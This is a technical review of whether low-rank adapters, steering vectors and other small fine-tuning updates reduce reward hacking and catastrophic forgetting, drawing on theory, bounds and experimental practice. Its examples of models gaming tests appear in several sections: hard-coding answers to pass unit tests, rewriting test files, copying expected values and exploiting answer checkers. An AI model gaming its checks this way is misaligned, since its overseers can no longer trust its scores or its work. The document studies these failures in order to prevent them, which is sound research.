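# Restricting fine-tuning degrees of freedom as a defense against reward hacking and forgetting

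## What small updates are and what they are meant to prevent

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices, store what it has learned. Developers first set these weights by pretraining the model on an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on far less material, to make it follow instructions, write code or decline dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can change every weight, or developers can freeze the weights and train only a small addition to them, sometimes a few thousand numbers for a model of several billion. Small additions became popular because they save memory and storage. They also matter for safety, because a model that can change only a little may have less scope to learn something harmful or lose something useful.

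### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning the material consists of prompts with worked answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the worked answer. For a prompt x and a worked answer y*, training minimizes

−Σₜ log π(y*ₜ | x, y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model learns to imitate text that somebody else wrote.

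In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of training on worked ones. A scorer gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It can also be a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs a set of tests, and the rewards are then called verifiable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes what each method is usually used for: supervised fine-tuning teaches format and the basis of instruction-following, preference training adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and training with verifiable rewards raises performance where a program can check the result.

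A worked answer can be wrong, but it offers no score to exploit. A reward does. Forgetting can follow from either kind of training.

### The forms an update can take

Each layer of the network multiplies its input by weight matrices. Take one such matrix, W, with d rows and k columns, so that an input x comes out as Wx. Full fine-tuning replaces W with

W + ΔW

and puts no restriction on ΔW, which has as many entries as W itself.

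LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps W frozen and restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices:

W + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling number. The inner width r is the rank. B usually starts at zero, so the product BA is zero and training begins from the original model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA*, hypothesizing that the change a model needs to adapt has a low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, they found that a rank of one or two could suffice for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. With rank-4 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

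The rank caps the number of independent directions in which the update can change a layer's output, but it doesn't restrict which directions the update can use. At rank 1, for example, B is a single column b, which can take any value during training. For every input, the adapter adds a multiple of b to the layer's output, and the input affects only the size of that multiple.

A steering vector leaves the matrices alone and acts on activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes a text. If h is the activation at a chosen layer, steering replaces it with

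h + v

and the same v goes in for every prompt. Researchers can compute v from the difference between activations on two contrasting sets of texts, or they can train it on a loss or a reward like any other update. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, built a more flexible relative, which rewrites the activation inside a small learned subspace and only at a few token positions. On the model LLaMA-7B they trained 0.031% as many numbers as the model has weights, against 0.826% for LoRA, and averaged 80.2% on eight commonsense benchmarks against LoRA's 74.7%. They took the LoRA score from an earlier paper, so the gap is not a clean one. Even so, a parameter count looks like a rough guide at best to what an update can do.

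Prefix tuning trains artificial vectors and places them before the input, while all weights stay frozen. The model then processes

(p₁, …, pₘ, x₁, …, xₙ)

in place of the n real tokens alone. The vectors p correspond to no actual words, but the attention mechanism mixes information from them into the representation of every real token. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, use "prompt tuning" for vectors at the input only, and reserve "prefix tuning" for trained vectors inside the attention calculation. The looser usage covers both. Hu and colleagues found prefixes hard to optimize: adding trainable parameters did not reliably improve performance, and the prefix takes up room that the task's own text could have used.

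A dictionary-restricted update also shifts the activation, but only along directions from a fixed list:

h + Dv, with v sparse

The columns of D are the permitted directions, and v is now a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers can often match a direction to a recognizable concept, so they can inspect which concepts the training strengthened or weakened. Most of the restriction comes from sparsity, because the set normally contains more directions than the activation has dimensions, and with dense coefficients Dv could equal almost any vector.

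Models of about eight billion weights commonly contain matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. Full fine-tuning can change all 16,777,216 entries of such a matrix. LoRA at rank 8 trains (4,096 + 4,096) × 8 = 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many.

| Update | Form | Numbers to train at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | W + ΔW | 16,777,216 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | W + (α/r)BA | 65,536 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | W + (α/r)BA | 8,192 |
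| Prefix of ten input vectors | (p₁, …, p₁₀, x₁, …, xₙ) | 40,960 |
| One steering vector | h + v | 4,096 |
| Dictionary-restricted update | h + Dv | one per nonzero entry of v |

The LoRA and full fine-tuning figures are for a single matrix, and a model has hundreds. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that rank-1 LoRA on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. A steering vector at one layer of that model has about 1/700 as many.

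None of these methods limits how far training can move the model. A rank-1 adapter can have very large entries, and a large enough steering vector will overwhelm the activation it is added to and make the output incoherent. The size of an update is separate from its number of parameters and depends largely on the training settings.

### The two harms

Designers cannot fully specify what they want from an answer, so they train on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the true objective as r*(x, y) and the proxy as r̃(x, y). Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that raise r̃ while lowering r*.

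Suppose, for example, that a model must write a function that decides whether a number is prime, and the reward is the share of tests passed. The tests try 2, 9, 13 and 21. The model could write a proper primality check, or it could write a function that returns "true" for 2 and 13 and "false" for everything else, which passes every test but gets 3 wrong. Both programs earn the same proxy reward. If special-casing comes more easily to the model than correct code does, training will reinforce it. Wang and colleagues also list cruder versions, in which a model with access to the test files rewrites the tests, and subtler ones, such as padding an answer because the scorer tends to favour length.

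Reward overoptimization is the same problem viewed over a training run. Early on, the proxy reward and true quality usually rise together. Past some point, the proxy keeps rising while true quality falls, because strong optimization pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the scorer. This can happen without the model exploiting any single identifiable trick.

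Forgetting is the loss of a model's earlier abilities or behaviour through fine-tuning. Researchers measure it as a drop in scores on tests unrelated to the new task, or as a rise in the model's prediction error on general text. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reports that most of the loss showed up where the model had to produce something: code, mathematics, answers in a required format, or refusals of harmful requests. Multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable, so a study that checked only those could miss much of the damage.

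A more general gauge of change is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model before fine-tuning:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

The average is over answers y that the fine-tuned model generates. If the reference model answers "yes" and "no" equally often and the fine-tuned model answers "yes" nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. KL divergence measures both wanted and unwanted change, so a model that has learned its task well will also have some divergence.

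Standard RLHF already penalizes KL divergence from the reference model. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), where the designer sets β. The larger β is, the more a change must increase the reward to be worth making. This penalty limits how far the model's behaviour moves, whereas a small update limits the form of the change. A developer can apply both at once.

### The hypothesis and its rival

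There are two arguments for small updates as a defence. First, the model has to learn an exploit, and an update with few parameters or few directions may be unable to express it, or may be able to express it only by doing worse on the task that earns most of the reward. Second, a model's existing abilities depend on its weights, so a method that freezes those weights and adds something small should leave more of those abilities intact.

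Both parts are plausible, but neither follows from the definitions. An exploit may need less room in the update than the task does. Writing correct programs for a wide range of problems takes a great deal of knowledge, while a model that can already read code may need only a small change to start looking at the tests and returning the expected values. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that optimization drifts toward outputs the scorer misjudges partly because high reward takes less computation to reach that way, and that surface features such as length take less computation to produce than better reasoning. This is a hypothesis about computation, and they do not measure how many parameters an exploit needs. If the same holds for parameters, tightening the limit would stop the model from learning the task before it stopped the exploit.

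If pretraining has already taught the model to program, fine-tuning only has to draw that ability out, so the honest solution may be a small change too. Whether a limit on update size favors the honest solution or the hack depends on which is the smaller change from that particular starting model, and the answer can differ between tasks. Small updates can also hold more information than their size suggests. Thinking Machines estimates that common policy-gradient methods of reinforcement learning absorb on the order of one bit per generated answer, because the model receives only a single score for each. By that estimate, even a rank-1 adapter has more capacity than a typical run needs, and that capacity can hold a hack as well as an honest solution.

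The argument about disturbance also needs care, because frozen weights do not mean frozen behaviour. Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly. While it is in place, however, it acts on every input that passes through the layer, including those that have nothing to do with the new task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, approximate the damage with a short expansion. Pretraining leaves the model near a minimum of its pretraining loss L, where the slope is close to zero, so a small weight change Δθ raises that loss by about

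½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

where H is the matrix of the loss's curvatures at that point. The increase depends on how large the change is and on whether it points in steep or flat directions. The number of trained parameters does not appear. A small update will forget less if it tends to make smaller changes, or changes in flatter directions, and whether it does so is an empirical question. Size alone may not settle it either: Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of how far the weights had moved and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not.

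### What a fair comparison needs

If a model trained with LoRA hacks less and forgets less than one trained with full fine-tuning, using the same settings for the same number of steps, it may simply have learned less. The most likely cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

The best learning rate for LoRA is often about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines swept the rate separately for each method on 14 Llama and Qwen models and fitted a ratio of 9.8. For runs of fewer than about a hundred steps, preliminary evidence pointed to a ratio closer to 15, since the adapter's B matrix starts at zero and the adapter learns slowly at first. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* warns that people often mistakenly keep their full fine-tuning rate when they switch to LoRA. An adapter trained at that rate barely changes the model, so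 the model has little opportunity to find an exploit or lose an ability.

The tenfold ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning is a rule of thumb with no settled theory behind it, and it depends on how the adapter is set up. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) shows that if B starts random and A starts at zero, with the multiplier in front of BA fixed at 1, LoRA's best rate matches that of full fine-tuning at every rank. With the usual starting values and the same multiplier, the best rate falls as the rank grows, and quadrupling the rank halves it. A study that varies the rank to test whether smaller adapters reduce reward hacking can therefore go wrong if it holds the learning rate constant in a setup where the best rate changes with rank, even if it includes no comparison with full fine-tuning.

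Tuning the learning rate can change the result of a comparison between fine-tuning methods. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, and the first test was inconclusive. A second test, again with 15 runs per method, used a learning rate chosen separately for each. LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, making them equivalent within one percentage point. LoRA had gained 1.88 points from its new rate, while full fine-tuning had lost 0.56.

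Many papers did not take this precaution. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 papers on LoRA and its variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned ten methods properly, the methods' peak scores were within one or two percent of each other. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, applied a stricter standard to 64 method papers. They could confirm only seven that chose each method's learning rate from at least three candidates using separate validation data. Only nine clearly reported repeated training runs of both methods and the resulting uncertainty. These audits mostly concern task scores, but a poorly chosen learning rate distorts measurements of forgetting and reward hacking at least as much.

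Settings with nearly the same task score can differ widely in how much they make a model forget, so tuning for the best score is not enough. Joshi and colleagues used full fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, and compared two settings of learning rate and batch size. The gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. An experimenter who chose the setting with the higher task score would have reported severe forgetting and perhaps blamed full fine-tuning.

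The remedy is to compare methods at equal task performance, across a range of settings. Liu and colleagues trained each method at many learning rates, saved checkpoints along the way, and plotted how much each checkpoint had learned against how much it had forgotten. The best checkpoints of each method form a frontier, which can be compared with the frontiers of other methods. This comparison matters because, as they point out, full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate also "learns less and forgets less", which is how LoRA is commonly summarized.

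*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured forgetting in a model that matches images with text. At the settings selected for each method, full fine-tuning on a satellite-image task reached 97.2% accuracy and kept 41.2% of the model's earlier accuracy on a separate image test. LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%, so it retained much more with only two points less accuracy on the task. But changing the learning rate within full fine-tuning alone moved retention between 55.0% and 3.7%, a wider spread than the gap between the two methods.

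For reward hacking, "equal task performance" has to mean equal performance on the true objective, measured by hidden tests or a scorer not used in training, because hacking raises the proxy reward. The adapter also needs to stay in the same place across comparisons. Thinking Machines found that LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on the network's other large matrices with about the same number of parameters, so a weak result may be due more to the adapter's placement than its size.

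The last comparison is at equal KL divergence from the starting model. There is reason to expect this to matter for forgetting, because work reviewed in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) relates how much a model forgets to that divergence. If a small update does less harm than full fine-tuning at equal steps but the same harm at equal KL, its benefit comes from moving the model less, and a developer could get that benefit from full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, an earlier stop or a larger β. An advantage that remains at equal KL would be better evidence that the restriction has an effect of its own. However, KL divergence is an average, normally over prompts like those in training, so two models with the same average can have changed on quite different prompts.

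## What theory says a limit on trainable parameters can guarantee

Several theorems relate the size of an update to a model's behaviour after training. Most of them concern whether the model will earn as much reward on new prompts as it did in training. Reward hacking is mainly a different problem, because a hack can work just as well on new prompts.

### Two gaps

Write R̂ for the average proxy reward that a fine-tuned model earns on its training prompts, and R for the average proxy reward it would earn on new prompts of the same kind. Write V for its average score on those new prompts under the true objective, measured on the same scale. Then

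R̂ − V = (R̂ − R) + (R − V)

The difference R̂ − R is the generalization gap, and R − V is the proxy gap.

A model trained to write programs that pass tests might memorize the right output for every training problem. It will then fail on new problems, so its generalization gap is large. If it instead learns to open the test file and copy out the expected values, the trick works on new problems too, so the generalization gap is close to zero but the proxy gap is large. Limiting the model's capacity can hinder memorization, because storing thousands of separate answers requires a lot of capacity, but it has no such direct effect on a single trick that works on every problem.

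A formal result gives some reason to hope that restricting the model could also help with the proxy gap. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions; here, a model with particular weights.) They prove that if the set includes some policy together with every slight variation of it, the pair is hackable unless one reward is constant or both rank all policies identically. For a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that doesn't fall under either exception. They conclude that, in practice, preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the possible policies or the optimization.

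A small update limits the possible policies, but these theorems offer little support for using it as a defense. An adapter with few parameters normally reaches only a thin slice of policy space, so the impossibility result need not apply. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such a slice that allows an unhackable pair and one that does not. Rounding the adapter's parameters to a fixed list of values makes the set of possible policies finite, which guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but not that the developer's existing proxy is safe.

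Tighter restriction is not always safer. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the result for finite sets of policies by adding a condition on visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, any two non-constant rewards either rank the policies identically or are hackable. This is because each reward rises or falls steadily along the line, so two rewards must order every pair of policies either the same way or the opposite way.

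Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot. Cleaning the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen is worth 1 each, but the proxy reward counts only the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much, so it is hackable even if those are the robot's only two policies. If the robot can instead clean nothing, the attic, the attic and bedroom, or all three rooms, the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although there are four policies. Safety therefore depends on which policies remain, and a cap on trainable parameters selects them by how easily the update can express them, without reference to the true objective.

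### Few parameters and new prompts

The idea that fine-tuning needs few parameters predates LoRA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only d numbers and used a fixed random projection P to spread them over all the model's weights:

θ = θ₀ + Pθ_d

Here θ₀ is the pretrained model and θ_d is the short list of d trained numbers. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, the intrinsic dimension was 207 for judging whether two sentences were paraphrases and 774 for judging whether two questions meant the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer trained numbers, and so did a model with more pretraining.

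They then applied a standard result from learning theory. With m training examples, with high probability,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + O(√(d/m))

The paraphrase task had about 3,700 training examples, so √(d/m) is about 0.24. The question task had about 363,000, which gives about 0.05. The O hides a constant, so these figures indicate only the rough scale. If d were hundreds of millions of free parameters, the term for the paraphrase task would exceed 100, which is useless as a bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The guarantee covers only models trained inside the random subspace, and Aghajanyan and colleagues left open whether ordinary fine-tuning stays within a similar subspace.

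This guarantee covers the generalization gap, which is based on error measured against the labels. If the labels contain a systematic mistake, a model with low error on new examples reliably reproduces that mistake.

### How much information a reward supplies

The estimate that policy-gradient training absorbs about one bit per generated answer comes from a short argument by Thinking Machines. After each answer, the basic algorithm changes the weights in proportion to

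G = S × Adv

S is the direction in weight space that would make the answer more likely. Adv, the advantage, is a single number that measures how much better the answer scored than expected. The model and its answer determine S before scoring, so the gradient G can carry information about the reward function only through Adv. By the data processing inequality, the information gained is at most the entropy of Adv. If Adv takes one of K values, this is at most log₂ K bits, however large the model is.

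In one of the company's experiments, the model generated 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per answer, the run supplied about 320,000 bits of information. Earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so about 160,000 parameters could hold all of it, and a rank-1 adapter for the same model has about 3 million. Supervised fine-tuning supplies far more information, roughly one bit per token, or a thousand bits for a thousand-token answer.

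Thinking Machines used the argument to explain why rank-1 LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. Capacity could start to limit learning in much smaller updates, such as a single steering vector or the 13-parameter updates that some researchers have trained. Even then, the limit would be on how much information the update can store about the proxy reward, and that information reflects the true objective only to the extent that the proxy does.

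One bit per answer is also an upper limit. For example, a model that never earns a reward has an advantage of zero every time and learns nothing. The argument covers only policy-gradient methods, and other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more information from each answer.

The count of bits also does not predict how much a model's behaviour will change. Pretraining can draw up to log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits from every token, so on this count reinforcement learning should be many orders of magnitude less efficient. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) rules out the answers themselves as the explanation for why it still works, because supervised training on the same answers, with a signal at every token, does not bring gains of that order over policy gradients. One plausible reading is that a few bits have a large effect when they are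 used to select among things the model can already do.

### Compression bounds for verifiable rewards

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculated useful numerical bounds on how well small updates to a model with four billion weights generalize to new prompts. Their proof starts with a single update chosen before anyone has seen the training prompts. If rewards span a range Δ and there are m prompts, the probability that the average training reward exceeds the true average by more than t is at most exp(−2mt²/Δ²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

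Training chooses the update after seeing the prompts, so the guarantee has to hold for every candidate update at once. The proof divides a total allowed failure probability δ among the candidates and gives larger shares to those with shorter descriptions. A candidate whose compressed description takes C bits gets a share of roughly 2⁻ᶜ. Generated answers are random too, and the proof handles this by treating each answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the update and some random noise drawn independently of both. With n answers per prompt, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every candidate update,

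R ≥ R̂ − Δ(1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

The guarantee tightens with more prompts and loosens with a longer description.

To get C low enough, Zhu and colleagues trained an ordinary rank-64 LoRA adapter with reinforcement learning and then trained a far smaller adapter to imitate it. The small adapter had 3,984 trainable numbers, 16 at each of 249 places in the network, and they rounded each number to one of five values. The updates took up between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte, and kept 84–97% of the larger adapter's accuracy. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the small adapter's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

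For mathematics, C was 7,726 bits, with 456,285 prompts and 64 answers per prompt. At 95% confidence, the formula subtracts about 8.6 points, plus another 2.2 because accuracy was measured on a sample of 4,096 prompts. With the same number of prompts, the subtraction would reach 100 points at about a million bits. Ordinary rank-1 LoRA on the same model exceeded that limit at every level of rounding the researchers tried. The guarantee therefore holds, but only for updates far smaller than those most developers would call small.

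The reward R in this bound is the verifier's score, which records whether the final answer matched or the program passed its tests. Suppose a model reaches 95% on the mathematics prompts entirely by exploiting a flaw in the answer checker. With the figures above, the theorem guarantees that the exploit generalizes, and that the model will still score at least about 84% on new prompts marked by the same checker.

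A short description rules out cheating by memorizing every answer, because a table of answers to 456,285 problems cannot fit into 7,726 bits. A trick that works the same way on every prompt may fit easily, so severe compression should shift any remaining hacking from memorized answers to general exploits.

The bound also does not depend on how training found the update. Zhu and colleagues relied on this when they used a large adapter for exploration but computed the bound from the small one alone. A compact final update is therefore not evidence that the search for it was restricted. If the large adapter had discovered a hack, the small one could have learned it by imitation.

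The formula does allow a score other than the training reward, as long as it can be computed on the prompts. With scores for the true objective, it would bound V directly. But a developer who has such scores can get more assurance, and more easily, from a hidden test than from a smaller adapter. In a companion theorem, Zhu and colleagues show that the compression term vanishes if the test prompts played no part in choosing the model. With 4,096 fresh prompts and 64 answers to each, the guaranteed score at 95% confidence is only about 2.4 points below the measured score, no matter how many parameters were free to change.

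### Rank and distance from the starting model

A limit on parameters might still narrow the proxy gap indirectly, by keeping the model close to where it started. Closeness in KL divergence does give some protection. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if a reward's values under the reference model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², then

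E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √(2σ² × KL(π ‖ π_ref))

The inequality holds for any such reward, including the true objective with its sign reversed, so it also limits how far true quality can fall. At a divergence of 0.02, true quality can fall by at most a fifth of σ.

The same inequality limits honest improvement by the same amount. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) sharpens this for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, and proves that the divergences in both directions, added together, determine its gain in reward. In the notation used earlier,

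E_π[r] − E_ref[r] = β × [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)]

A model that hardly moves hardly gains, whether the gain would have come from better work or from a hack.

The protection also depends on how the reward's errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a proxy equal to true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that rare answers get enormous scores by mistake, a model can produce those answers very occasionally. Its average proxy reward then grows without limit while its KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero and its true quality stays no better than the base model's. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Kwa et al. found the scores of two open reward models mostly consistent with light tails, but they doubt that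 errors are independent of quality in practice. A pass-or-fail reward is bounded, so its average cannot grow without limit, but a model can still earn the maximum by cheating.

If low rank reliably kept KL divergence small, then, it would provide a modest safeguard. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, offer a theorem to that effect. (GRPO is a policy-gradient method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt.) They analyse a single layer whose outputs are

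π(x) = σ((W₀ + BA)x)

where σ is now the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Plain gradient descent moves the LoRA matrices from A₀ and B₀ by total amounts ΔA and ΔB. To first order, the input to the sigmoid changes by

Δz ≈ B₀ΔA x + ΔB A₀x

and each log-probability changes by no more than the corresponding entry of Δz. If μ is an upper limit on those changes, the KL divergence is at most μeᵘ with u = μ. They obtain

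μ(r) = √(rk) × (‖B₀‖ ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ ‖ΔB‖)

where k is the input width and ‖·‖ is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The √k comes from the typical length of an input, and the √r from the fact that ΔA and ΔB have rank at most r. Finally they bound the size of the matrices over t steps at learning rate η, with G as a limit on the gradient, and conclude that with high probability the divergence is at most about M × exp(M), where

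M = c(2√r + √d + √k)²  and  c = η√k G t(1 + η√k G)ᵗ

The bound grows with the rank r. It assumes one layer, sigmoid outputs with yes-or-no labels, plain gradient descent at a fixed rate, and changes small enough for the first-order approximation to hold. It also assumes random inputs and random starting values for both A and B. Rottman and colleagues present the bound as qualitative intuition, and note that in a deep network later layers could amplify a small change in an early layer.

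Even under those assumptions, rank has little effect. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, raising the rank from 1 to 128 increases the squared bracket by a third, from 16,900 to about 22,700. Doubling the number of steps more than doubles c. With G = 1 and the learning rate and 300 steps used in the paper's experiments, M is already about 1,800 at rank 1, and M × exp(M) is so large that the bound rules nothing out.

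The √r in μ(r) also loosens the bound unnecessarily, because ‖ΔA‖ already limits how far ΔA can stretch an input. The published algebra drops √(rk) before reaching the final formula. Dropping √r is harmless, but √k should have stayed, which would make the bound even looser. The remaining dependence on rank comes from the random starting matrices. Thinking Machines shows that with LoRA's usual starting values and scaling, the expected first change to the weights is the same at every rank. In its experiments, the learning curves for different ranks were nearly identical early in training.

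The theorem's upper bound on divergence rises with rank, but this does not imply that the divergence itself does. Adapters of rank 4 and rank 128 could both fall far below their bounds, with equal divergence or with the rank-4 adapter diverging more. Rottman and colleagues did observe divergence growing with rank in short training runs.

A short calculation makes exact the earlier point that low rank does not mean a small change. Take the update

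ΔW = s × uvᵀ

where u and v are fixed vectors of length 1 and s is a number. Its rank is 1 for every nonzero s. For an input x it changes the layer's output by s(v·x)u, and unless v·x is exactly zero, that change grows without limit as s grows. Compare the update 0.001 × I, where I is the identity matrix. At width 4,096 it has rank 4,096, the maximum, yet it shifts each output by only a thousandth of the length of the input.

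The effect on probabilities depends on the starting model. Suppose the layer's output feeds directly into a choice between two tokens that start out equally likely, and the rank-1 update adds s to the score of one of them. At s = 1, that token's probability is 73% and the KL divergence is 0.11. At s = 5, the probability is above 99% and the divergence is 0.65, near its limit of ln 2. If the token's probability started at one in a thousand, the limit would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Divergences also add up over the tokens of a long answer. Training can reach a large s by taking many steps or large ones, unless something else, such as weight decay or a KL penalty, limits it.

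A single rank-1 change can evidently destroy most of what a model knows. ROME changes one fact stored in a language model, such as who holds an office, by adding a rank-1 matrix to one layer. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied ROME edits that wrecked the model. The worst single edit raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity on the test texts from 68.77 to 26,084.66 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The formula for the update includes a division, and the divisor averaged 0.04 in the harmful cases, against 9.60 in normal ones, which made the harmful updates enormous. When Yang and colleagues corrected the calculation, the updates were still rank 1, but the highest perplexity on the same cases was 70.71.

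### What an exploit costs in bits

How much information does it take to make a model hack? If the starting model already produces the exploit now and then, training has only to select it. Let q be the probability that the starting model uses the exploit on a given prompt. A model that always uses it, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of

ln(1/q)

from the original. For an exploit that turns up once in a thousand answers, this is 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits (a nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits). At one in a million it is about 20 bits.

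Selection without training gives a similar figure. If a developer draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward, Mroueh proves that the KL divergence from the starting model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 1,000, this bound is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, and an exploit that occurs in one answer in a thousand has about a 63% chance of appearing among the candidates. If it appears and earns the highest reward, the developer selects it without changing any weights. Occasional hacking requires even less divergence. By a formula that Kwa and colleagues use, raising the exploit's frequency from one answer in a thousand to one in ten takes less than half a nat.

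Ten or 20 bits of selection is small beside the 320,000 bits that a modest reinforcement learning run can supply, or the 3,426 bits of the smallest update that Zhu and colleagues trained. The exploit would also appear often during training, since even one that occurs in one of every thousand answers would appear about 320 times in 320,000 answers. A budget too small for those 10 or 20 bits would leave little room for learning the task.

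The comparison is imperfect because KL divergence measures information in the model's behaviour, an update's description length measures information in its weights, and no general rule converts one into the other. A behaviour that takes 10 bits to select may take many more to write into an adapter if no single direction in the weights switches it on across different prompts. The argument therefore makes it plausible that small updates can encode exploits that take few bits to select, but it does not prove that a given adapter can express them.

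The same calculation applies to honest solutions. If the starting model solves a problem correctly one time in four, selecting the correct behaviour takes two bits, fewer than the roughly 10 needed to select an exploit it uses one time in a thousand. If it solves the problem only once in 100,000 attempts, selecting the honest solution takes about 17 bits, more than the exploit needs. By this calculation, a tight limit would favour honest solutions on tasks the model can nearly do already and favour hacking on tasks beyond its reach, which are often the ones developers most want to train on.

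Limits on information are effective against exploits that the starting model would almost never produce. Kwa and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of tokens that a reward model scored highly. The highest-scoring string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. A model that output it just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Reinforcement learning would be very unlikely to find such a string, with or without a cap on parameters.

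## Forgetting under low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

The main source for the idea that low-rank adapters protect a model's earlier abilities is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). In most of its experiments, models trained with LoRA forgot less than fully fine-tuned models, and they usually learned less too. Later papers disagree about whether LoRA causes less forgetting for the same amount of learning, or less forgetting only because the model learns less.

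### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on code and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python files or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning made up to 16 passes over questions with worked answers, either about 73 million tokens of programming exercises or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems. The LoRA adapters had rank 16, 64 or 256 and covered all the main weight matrices in every layer. The researchers swept learning rates separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

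They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems graded by running the model's code against tests, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. Joshi and colleagues later found that scores of this kind are the slowest to fall, so the models may have forgotten more than these averages indicate.

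The task scores below are each method's best, except for the rank-64 score, which comes from the fourth pass. The retained scores may come from a different checkpoint of the same run.

| Training | LoRA rank | Task score, full | Task score, LoRA | Retained, full | Retained, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 256 | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 64 | 0.497 | 0.417 | 0.414 | 0.509 |
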